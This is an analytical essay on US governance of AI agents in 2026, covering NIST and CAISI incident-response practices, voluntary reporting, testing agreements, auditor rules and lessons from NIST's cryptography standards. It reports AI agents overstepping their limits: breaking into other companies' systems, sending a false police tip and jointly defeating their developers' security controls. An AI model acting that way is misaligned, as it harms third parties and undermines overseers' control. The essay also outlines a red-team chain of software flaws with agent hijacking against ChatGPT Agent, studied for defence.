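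Japan's AI Safety Institute has also concluded that the SP 800-61 approach isn't enough. The institute argues that responders can't observe the reasons for an AI system's decisions and may not be able to control its abnormal behaviour. If they don't know how far the damage extends, they may shut down far more than they need to. At a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule operations, for example, the shutdown itself could do serious harm.

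NIST has also studied the monitoring of AI systems after release in its report AI 800-4, which identifies current practices and problems using workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of published research. This method can show what people who monitor AI systems find difficult, but it can't show how many failures they miss. NIST may also revise its guides to managing logs (SP 800-92) and sharing information about threats (SP 800-150).

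None of this work has a deadline. The October practices came out five months after the workshop, which is quick for three agencies, but they apply mainly to a few developers and evaluators. Part B, which would help everyone else deal with misbehaving agents, is still only a possibility.

### The organisations on the receiving end

In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive mainly objects that the October document neglects the victims. He writes that none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, yet organisations that do so are "the only audience the document names". He also objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out hijackings, and that the monitoring advice omits the credentials a deployed agent uses to act.

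Parts of this are overstated. As he acknowledges, the agencies say that the practices may also apply to companies that use agents. Practice 8 also deals directly with victims. It calls on operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. The document omits hijackings because they are cybersecurity incidents, which the existing guide covers and Part A would cover in more detail.

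SP 800-61 also already applies to the victim's side of a control incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff needed to find the intruder, remove it and repair the damage, as they would have if the intruder had been a person.

But he is right that a victim of another company's agent has unusual problems. It may not learn for months that an agent was involved, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If the notice came on day 84, investigators would have six days to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. By then, logs kept for 90 days would have been gone. A voluntary practice can include notifying victims, but it carries no penalty for developers that notify them too late.

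The developer also can't clean up everything. The document tells it to revoke the credentials it controls, but victims must cancel their own. For example, OpenCode's hosted coding service exposed some users' access keys for other companies' AI models, and Lebanon24 reports that users found unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. Only the account holder and the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder might not have known about the leak.

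The executive therefore recommends that companies keep logs for longer, search for anything an agent left behind, and put notification terms in their contracts with suppliers. Following this advice takes little effort compared with investigating an incident without evidence. But the contract terms would help only a supplier's customers, and Hugging Face would have needed the developer's cooperation even if it had never been a customer.

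The makeup of the consortium's group may explain part of the gap. NIST set up Task Group 8, whose members commented on the practices, for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations know much more about how a test goes wrong than about what it is like to receive a notice 84 days later. NIST says it may cover agent systems further in future phases. It could invite affected organisations to the exercises it plans to hold and ask them what they needed from the developer in the first few days.

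### What voluntary reports can reveal

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments to learn from one another and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event.

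The October practices include both. Companies should meet any legal duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. After that, the agencies ask them to tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA voluntarily about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Other developers would learn little from reading only that "an attacker accessed three servers", but if they read that the agent found a password in a forgotten file, they would know where to look in their own systems.

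Incident reports can reveal what caused an incident and which controls failed. Reports of near-misses are especially useful because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) argues for emergency plans for cases in which people fail to restrain an autonomous AI system. Because such cases could be catastrophic, most of the lessons for handling them have to come from smaller failures.

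Voluntary reports can't show how common incidents are. The number of reports is roughly

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, detects 80% of them and reports half of those, so it files 40 reports. Another has 200 incidents but detects only 20% and also reports half, so it files 20. The second developer appears twice as safe although it had twice as many incidents. If it then improved its monitoring, its reports would rise and its agents would seem to be getting worse. Publishing the number of runs, as Anthropic did, helps but doesn't reveal the incidents the company missed.

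Companies also have reasons not to report, as Mallah told NIST in the consultation. An honest account of a failure could embarrass a developer or help someone sue it. The National Law Review notes that the October document doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to plan their investigations with a lawyer to preserve that protection. That is sensible for the company, but the resulting reports may leave out the most instructive details.

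Mandatory reporting rules deal with only part of this. CISA has proposed that operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to the security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. A Senate bill would apply a similar 72-hour limit to security incidents at large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, The Vanguard USA reports. A deadline makes it harder to keep quiet about a known incident, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so nobody at Anthropic could have reported it within 72 hours of its being sent.

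A short deadline also tends to produce reports with little detail, since the company may not yet know the cause. A government could require a brief notice soon after discovery and invite a fuller voluntary account later. NIST's AI centre is a reasonable recipient for the fuller account because it can't fine the company. The centre would learn more if it regularly published the patterns it found, without naming the companies, so that those that reported also benefited.

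For the worst incidents, an outside investigation would be better than any company report, because the investigators would choose the questions. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have no regulatory role. Its findings would depend on the logs, weights and rejected tool calls that companies had kept, so the October advice on evidence is useful even to people who doubt that companies will report voluntarily.

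## Access to companies' systems, staff and independence

NIST's AI centre cannot force companies to report incidents or hand over models for testing, so it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. It also needs skilled staff and enough freedom to report what they find. In 2026 the centre signed agreements with three more companies, but it lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish.

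### The testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Neither round included Meta, whose agents were among those that took unauthorised actions later in 2026.

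The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

Testers need a model without safeguards to measure how much damage it could do in the wrong hands. For hijacking tests, they need the product as customers get it, with its scaffold, tools and safeguards. Preferably, they can also switch off one safeguard at a time to see which of them stops an attack.

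The public has no right to see the test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Customers learn of a finding only if the company or the government chooses to publish it.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

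In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company gave CAISI's team early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and that the team later red-teamed the released version.

The team found two new vulnerabilities of a kind found in ordinary software. At first they seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within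 one business day.

This is the clearest case of a public body directly making an agent safer. NIST's guidelines take months or years to write, and others must then follow them, whereas this repair reached every user of the product at once. The case also shows a limit of NIST's later request for information, which set ordinary software flaws aside, because here the danger came from a combination that included them. A conventional security team might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as harmless, and a team that knew only about language models might never have found them.

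The evidence comes almost entirely from the company that CAISI tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but gives neither the success rate nor the repair time, and refers readers to the companies' own blog posts. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% is based on. It's also impossible to know how many other flaws remained, or whether OpenAI's own testers would have found these two before an attacker did.

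The UK institute did a separate job. From May to August 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it received much deeper access for this:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
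- test accounts that OpenAI would not ban, and the option of having particular defences switched off

The two teams met about once a week. The British testers sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the testers tried again. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Developing an attack that worked against the whole system now set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished.

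OpenAI concludes that ongoing work of this kind yields more than a single test before release. That seems right, since products change after release and attackers keep trying. But testers who spend months helping to improve a safeguard may struggle to judge it impartially, so a different team should make the final assessment.

### Ten million dollars a year

This sort of testing requires people who understand both computer security and machine learning, whom AI companies also want to hire. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The article says that staff have left, but not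 how many remain.

The centre's work has meanwhile grown. Besides testing for five companies and writing guidance, it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, develop ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. A former Anthropic researcher took over in April 2026, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then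 became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

No law requires the centre to exist, so a president or commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it. Members of Congress from both parties have tried to change that.

| Proposal | What it would do for the centre | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Write the centre into law, and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts | Introduced on 26 February 2026. A committee approved an earlier version in 2024 |
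| Great American AI Act (House) | Write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027–2029 | Released as a discussion draft in June 2026 |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on the centre (House) | Write the centre into law and authorise funding | The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |

The details come from MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As of December, none of these proposals is known to have advanced beyond the June committee vote.

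The sum in the discussion draft is ten times the current allocation and would give the centre slightly more money than its British counterpart. However, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately after authorising it. Obernolte's main argument is continuity. He told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still dismiss the director or withhold a report unless Congress also wrote rules on those points.

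### Who decides what the centre does and publishes

The administration has given the centre several different jobs in a short time. At that January hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the centre should concentrate on standards, because that is what NIST is good at. In May, NIST announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the centre industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. In June, the president gave a central part of the testing to others.

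Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. NIST has only an advisory role, as the agencies in charge consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director.

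The same month, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article. They also had it remove the announcement of its May agreements. The centre continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre still publishes some research, so the Associated Press goes a little too far in saying that it "has stopped publishing its research". The centre has publicly assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only in June, and on 24 November NIST published the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people to do harmful things. But an institute that published the weaknesses of Chinese models and said nothing about American ones would mislead buyers even if every report were accurate.

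In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA, citing The Information, writes that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the AP's article fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

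Both could happen. There's no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the events of June show that political officials can decide whether the public sees one.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes a related complaint about the NSA's role. Companies will presumably learn how their own models scored, but the public won't know the threshold, how the government set it or whether it is applied consistently. Hickok points out that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. She accepts one reason for secrecy, that a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect.

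That reason is strong for tests of how well a model can hack, but much weaker for tests of how easily an agent can be hijacked, because the agent's customers most need those results. The institute can publish hijacking rates while keeping the current attacks secret. The order concerns only tests of hacking ability, so it doesn't require hijacking results to be classified.

### Depending on the companies

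A centre that tests by invitation also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. If it published an embarrassing finding against a company's wishes, the company could decline the next test. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers may similarly decide not to take part under the June order, and that the 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The companies are also among the centre's most useful supporters. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with officials the importance of preserving its power. This support may be sincere, since the centre found two serious flaws for OpenAI free of charge. But regulators and public laboratories can come to serve the industry they are meant to examine, which political scientists call capture. A laboratory that relies on the companies it examines to defend its budget is at greater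 risk of this than one with secure funding.

Companies have reasons to keep cooperating. They get free expert testing, and the government can pressure them in ways that NIST can't. For example, the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such pressure makes it riskier for a company to refuse, but it also gives companies a reason to hide things from a tester that reports to the White House.

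The simplest protection would be to agree on the terms of publication before testing starts. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. An agreement could let the centre publish a short summary after the repair or the deadline, whichever came first, and let the company correct factual errors but not veto the text. Companies could refuse these terms, but their refusal would be visible.

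### How NIST chose the AES cipher

NIST has worked with industry and the NSA for decades on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, where a hidden weakness can expose millions of people. Two of its cryptography standards show how a government institute can gain or lose outsiders' trust.

In January 1997, NIST announced that it wanted to replace the ageing cipher that the US government used for unclassified data. It asked for comments on the requirements before it invited designs. Anyone in the world could enter, provided they published the complete design, explained their choices and gave up royalties if they won. NIST accepted fifteen entries.

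Cryptographers, including the rival teams, then spent two years trying to break the candidate ciphers. They found serious weaknesses in several, and NIST cut the field to five in 1999. It held three public conferences and published its reasons at each stage. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in November 2001 Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA reviewed the finalists and measured how they would perform in hardware, and in 2003 it approved AES for classified information. AES now protects web traffic, phones and bank transfers around the world.

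Choosing a foreign design helped, because nobody could easily claim that the US government had planted a weakness in it. Public attempts to break it mattered more, because they made NIST's opinion only one of many, so people could trust AES without trusting NIST.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the missing explanation

Encryption also needs random numbers to make keys, because an attacker who can predict a key doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006, NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

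The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two published points, P and Q, on a curve with a special kind of arithmetic. In that arithmetic, s × P means P added to itself s times. If x( ) stands for a point's horizontal coordinate, each round works like this:

new secret: s′ = x(s × P)

output: x(s′ × Q), with 16 bits removed

Someone who sees the output can't normally work out the secret. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Then

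d × (s′ × Q) = s′ × (d × Q) = s′ × P

and x(s′ × P) is the generator's next secret. The attacker has to guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 tries, and a little more output shows which guess was right. From then on he can predict every number the generator produces, including encryption keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out publicly in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had kept such a d, and nobody has proved it since. But the standard didn't explain where Q came from, so nobody could rule it out. According to emails that NIST later released, a NIST employee asked about Q in 2004 and learned that the NSA had rejected a more open way of choosing it.

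NIST left the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, reopened the standard for comment and removed the generator from the revised version, which it completed in 2015. Later that year Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another, so anyone who gains control of a weakness of this kind can exploit it.

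| Procedure | AES | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the design | An open competition with fifteen entries | The NSA |
| Explanation | Designers had to justify their choices | None for the origin of Q |
| Criticism | Removed weak candidates before approval | Had little effect for six years |
| The NSA's role | One adviser among many | Supplier of the design |

NIST asked an outside panel of experts to review what had gone wrong. In 2014, the panel advised it to hire more cryptographers and to be able to reject the NSA's advice when the evidence justified doing so. In 2016, NIST published a written procedure for its cryptographic standards that includes transparency and openness among its principles and explains how NIST works with the NSA. The same year, it opened another worldwide competition, for encryption that would withstand quantum computers, and it published the first resulting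 standards in 2024. The reforms changed how NIST handles the NSA's advice, but US law still requires NIST to consult the agency.

### What the security agencies know

The case for working with the NSA is that it knows about attacks that nobody else does. In 1995, the NSA had NIST replace a two-year-old standard for computing digital fingerprints of files. The new version was only slightly different, and the agency gave almost no explanation for the change. Three years later, French researchers published an attack on the original that the new version resisted. The agency had used secret knowledge to make a public standard safer, and NIST would have been wrong to refuse its help.

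The agencies may know how foreign intelligence services plan to hijack AI agents, or may have seen attacks on classified networks that no company will hear about. A test designed without that knowledge could miss the most capable attackers.

Using such knowledge without taking it on faith is difficult, but outsiders can check some kinds of contribution far more easily than others. The October 2026 practices on agent incidents, which NIST wrote with the NSA, recommend that operators restrict network access and keep records of blocked tool calls. Any engineer can judge that advice without knowing who proposed it. NIST can also safely accept an attack supplied by the NSA, because it can run the attack against an agent and see whether it works. A secret threshold is more like Q, because outsiders have to accept the number without knowing where it came from.

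An AES-style competition could also work for defences against hijacking. NIST could publish an open agent and a set of tasks, invite anyone to submit a defence, and then invite everyone to try to break the submissions. This would be harder than running a competition for a cipher, because agents and their protocols change within months, while the AES process took almost five years, and because companies won't publish the models behind their products. A competition on an open-weight model would still show which designs survive a determined attack, and it wouldn't need any company's permission.

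Following the panel's 2014 advice takes staff, however. NIST can reject an agency's claim about agents only if it can test the claim itself, and on $10 million a year the AI centre has few people to spare for that.

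## How voluntary guidance reaches practice and law

NIST's advice makes agents safer only if someone follows it. Customers, insurers, auditors, legislators and judges can all give companies reasons to follow it, and some can make it mandatory.

| Route | Who applies the pressure | On whom | Whether it reaches agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal security law | The White House budget office and inspectors general | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Yes, but without controls written for agents |
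| Cloud authorisation | Federal agencies as buyers | Companies that sell them cloud services | Yes, if the agent is part of the service |
| Private contracts and audits | Business customers | Vendors | Only if the customer asks about agents |
| Insurance | Insurers | Companies that want cover | Through a few specialised policies |
| State law | State officials | Mostly the largest AI developers | Partly |
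| Negligence lawsuits | People who suffer harm | Any company | In principle, since the general rules apply to any technology |

### Federal agencies and their suppliers

Part of NIST's advice is already compulsory for federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires them to protect their information systems according to standards that NIST writes and the Secretary of Commerce issues. One of those standards requires agencies to choose their controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that is binding on the Treasury but optional for a bank. Agencies undergo an independent review every year, and a senior official has to accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. An agency that does badly faces difficult questions in Congress but is not fined.

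FISMA has no exemption for agents, so a federal office that connects an agent to its email needs this approval too. Until NIST finishes its overlays for agents, the official who signs it has to work out which of the usual controls a hostile email could get around.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) extends the same catalogue to cloud services that agencies buy. The provider usually hires an accredited assessor, who checks the service against more than 300 controls at the moderate level, and other agencies can reuse the result. Since vendors sell many agents as cloud services, FedRAMP reaches companies that FISMA alone would not. Private customers may also benefit, unless the vendor runs a separate, better protected version for the government. However, an assessor can confirm that a service encrypts its data and keeps logs without finding out how easily its agent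 can be hijacked.

The Defense Department's experience shows that compliance with security requirements needs to be checked. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle the department's sensitive information have had to follow SP 800-171, a shorter list that NIST derived from SP 800-53. At first, contractors vouched for their own compliance. In 2019, the department's inspector general found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. In November 2025, the department began phasing in a programme that will require many of them to pass an outside assessment. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can also face a fraud case. In 2025, the defence company Raytheon was among the firms that agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in its contracts.

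OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes a similar use of federal buying power. It combines third-party audits and safety evaluations with a "procurement gate", a condition on sales to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint reads as a list of obligations when its steps must happen in order, and that the most important steps depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. An agreed test is an obvious example, since a contracting officer can't reject an agent for failing a test that doesn't exist.

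### Certificates for agents

A hospital buying an agent to handle appointments can make security a condition of the contract. It would probably start by asking the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). But Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

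AIUC-1 is a private standard that covers AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. An accredited audit firm examines the agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts before issuing a certificate. AIUC then retests the agent every quarter. The audit firm Schellman (2026) describes AIUC-1 as putting several existing frameworks into operation, including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework has no certificate of its own, so AIUC-1 is one way to turn the framework's general advice into requirements an agent can pass or fail.

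Zeltser points out several weaknesses in AIUC-1. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could get certification for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, then sell the hospital one that cancels operations. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient.

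A larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. That incentive is real, but it works only if AIUC carries much of the risk itself and the losses arrive soon enough to affect its decisions. The incentive also doesn't extend to harms that AIUC's policies don't cover.

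Other insurers can press customers to adopt security measures without issuing certificates. They have long asked applicants for cyber cover about measures such as two-factor login, and they can refuse anyone who lacks them. To do the same for agents, insurers need to know which measures reduce claims, and they have little claims history to go on. An insurer can instead exclude AI from its policies, but that leaves the customer with the risk and gives no guidance on reducing it.

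In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). When the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation on 4 November, it described itself as one of only a few firms able to audit agents under AIUC-1.

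### The White House accord and its missing criteria

Outside auditors became part of federal policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. The companies promised four layers of control:

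1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Auditors compare evidence with criteria, and the only obvious criterion here is what the company intended. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company didn't write.

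Suppose one developer intends to block a test machine from connecting to any internet address outside a short list. Another intends to read a sample of its agents' logs once a month. Auditors could truthfully report that both developers' controls work as intended, yet the second developer's agents could break into a stranger's computer weeks before anyone noticed.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It says the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as a firm reviewing controls it helped design. Three days later, an auditor made a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies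 for a living* (2026), saying that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers have an interest in rules that favour established audit firms. Desai praises the offering from the AICPA and AIUC, and her firm was the first authorised to audit against AIUC-1. Even so, the gap she describes is evident in the accord's text.

As of early December, neither the companies nor the government is known to have published shared criteria. The next official step may be a report from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the report is due within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, but the report is to cover the risks and opportunities of AI in general.

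NIST already has some of the material an audit would need. An auditor could turn several of the October incident practices into questions with clear answers, such as whether the logs include tool calls that the system blocked, whether a test machine can reach an address that isn't on the approved list, and whether a planted decoy would set off an alarm. Other questions need a threshold that NIST hasn't set, such as how quickly a developer must detect an agent that has left its task.

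### Laws that refer to standards or regulate auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted from the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't say which standards to use, and a developer could describe an approach that uses very few. But developers must also comply with their own frameworks, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer whose framework promises to follow a voluntary NIST guideline is therefore legally required to follow it. SB 53 places no such duty on a hospital that only uses an agent.

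New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

In September 2026, California added two laws about auditors. One of them, AB 1405, will bar anyone who hasn't registered with the state from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", starting on 1 January 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, which would exclude the firm in Desai's example. They must also give the state a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of NIST and ISO, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. So NIST's documents become part of an auditor's working methods, even though no AI company has to follow them.

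SB 813 creates an optional, higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The state will designate auditors that can show they have the expertise to assess AI risks. They may take payment from the company they assess, but the amount may not depend on the result. When designating them, the state must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies.

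Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a developer to hire an auditor, and SB 813 makes this explicit, although AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. A covered audit is defined as one that checks controls "necessary for compliance with state law", so an audit under the White House accord that looks only at voluntary controls might not count, and the auditor might not have to register.

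SB 813 gives companies one modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. Legislators were right to drop that, because victims would have had no remedy if a certifier missed a flaw. The weaker incentive will probably attract fewer companies.

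On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security protocols. The order brings forward the publication of criteria for verifiers to 1 May 2027, and key work on the auditor registry to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In November, state officials and outside experts recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out these proposals, which still need legislation.

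Texas instead rewards companies that use NIST's advice. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovered its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework. Finding the violation through red-teaming also counts. But the act mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm, so the defence wouldn't help a company whose customers sued because a hijacked agent had leaked their records.

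Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several frameworks, including SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the controls of the Center for Internet Security. When a framework changes, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. Texas likewise refers to the latest version of NIST's profile. This approach largely avoids outdated references when legislatures are slow to update them, but it also lets NIST change what a company must do to earn the defence without a vote by legislators.

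### What a court would call reasonable care

Even without such a law, a person harmed by an agent can sue for negligence and argue that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often accept published standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. Despite NIST's disclaimers, a lawyer can use its advice to show that a precaution was well known and practical.

Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, but few other tugs had them at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that let its agent pay strangers without approval could likewise lose in court, even if all its competitors did the same.

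Victims can sue firms that are never audited and don't sell to the federal government. But lawsuits are slow, and many end in settlements that set no precedent. The victim also has to prove what the agent did, even though the company holds most of the logs.

### What official guidance takes from industry

Official guidance also draws on private work. When NIST published the first Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, it matched its goals to several existing catalogues, including an early version of the controls that the Center for Internet Security now maintains. Industry has also been quick to write guidance on agents. In December 2025, a month before NIST's request for information, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goals first. AIUC-1 already maps its controls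 to that list.

Developers' practices also feed into government guidance. NIST lists Anthropic's Model Context Protocol among the standards its identity project might use, and companies that build and test highly capable agents commented on the October incident practices. California will hold working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

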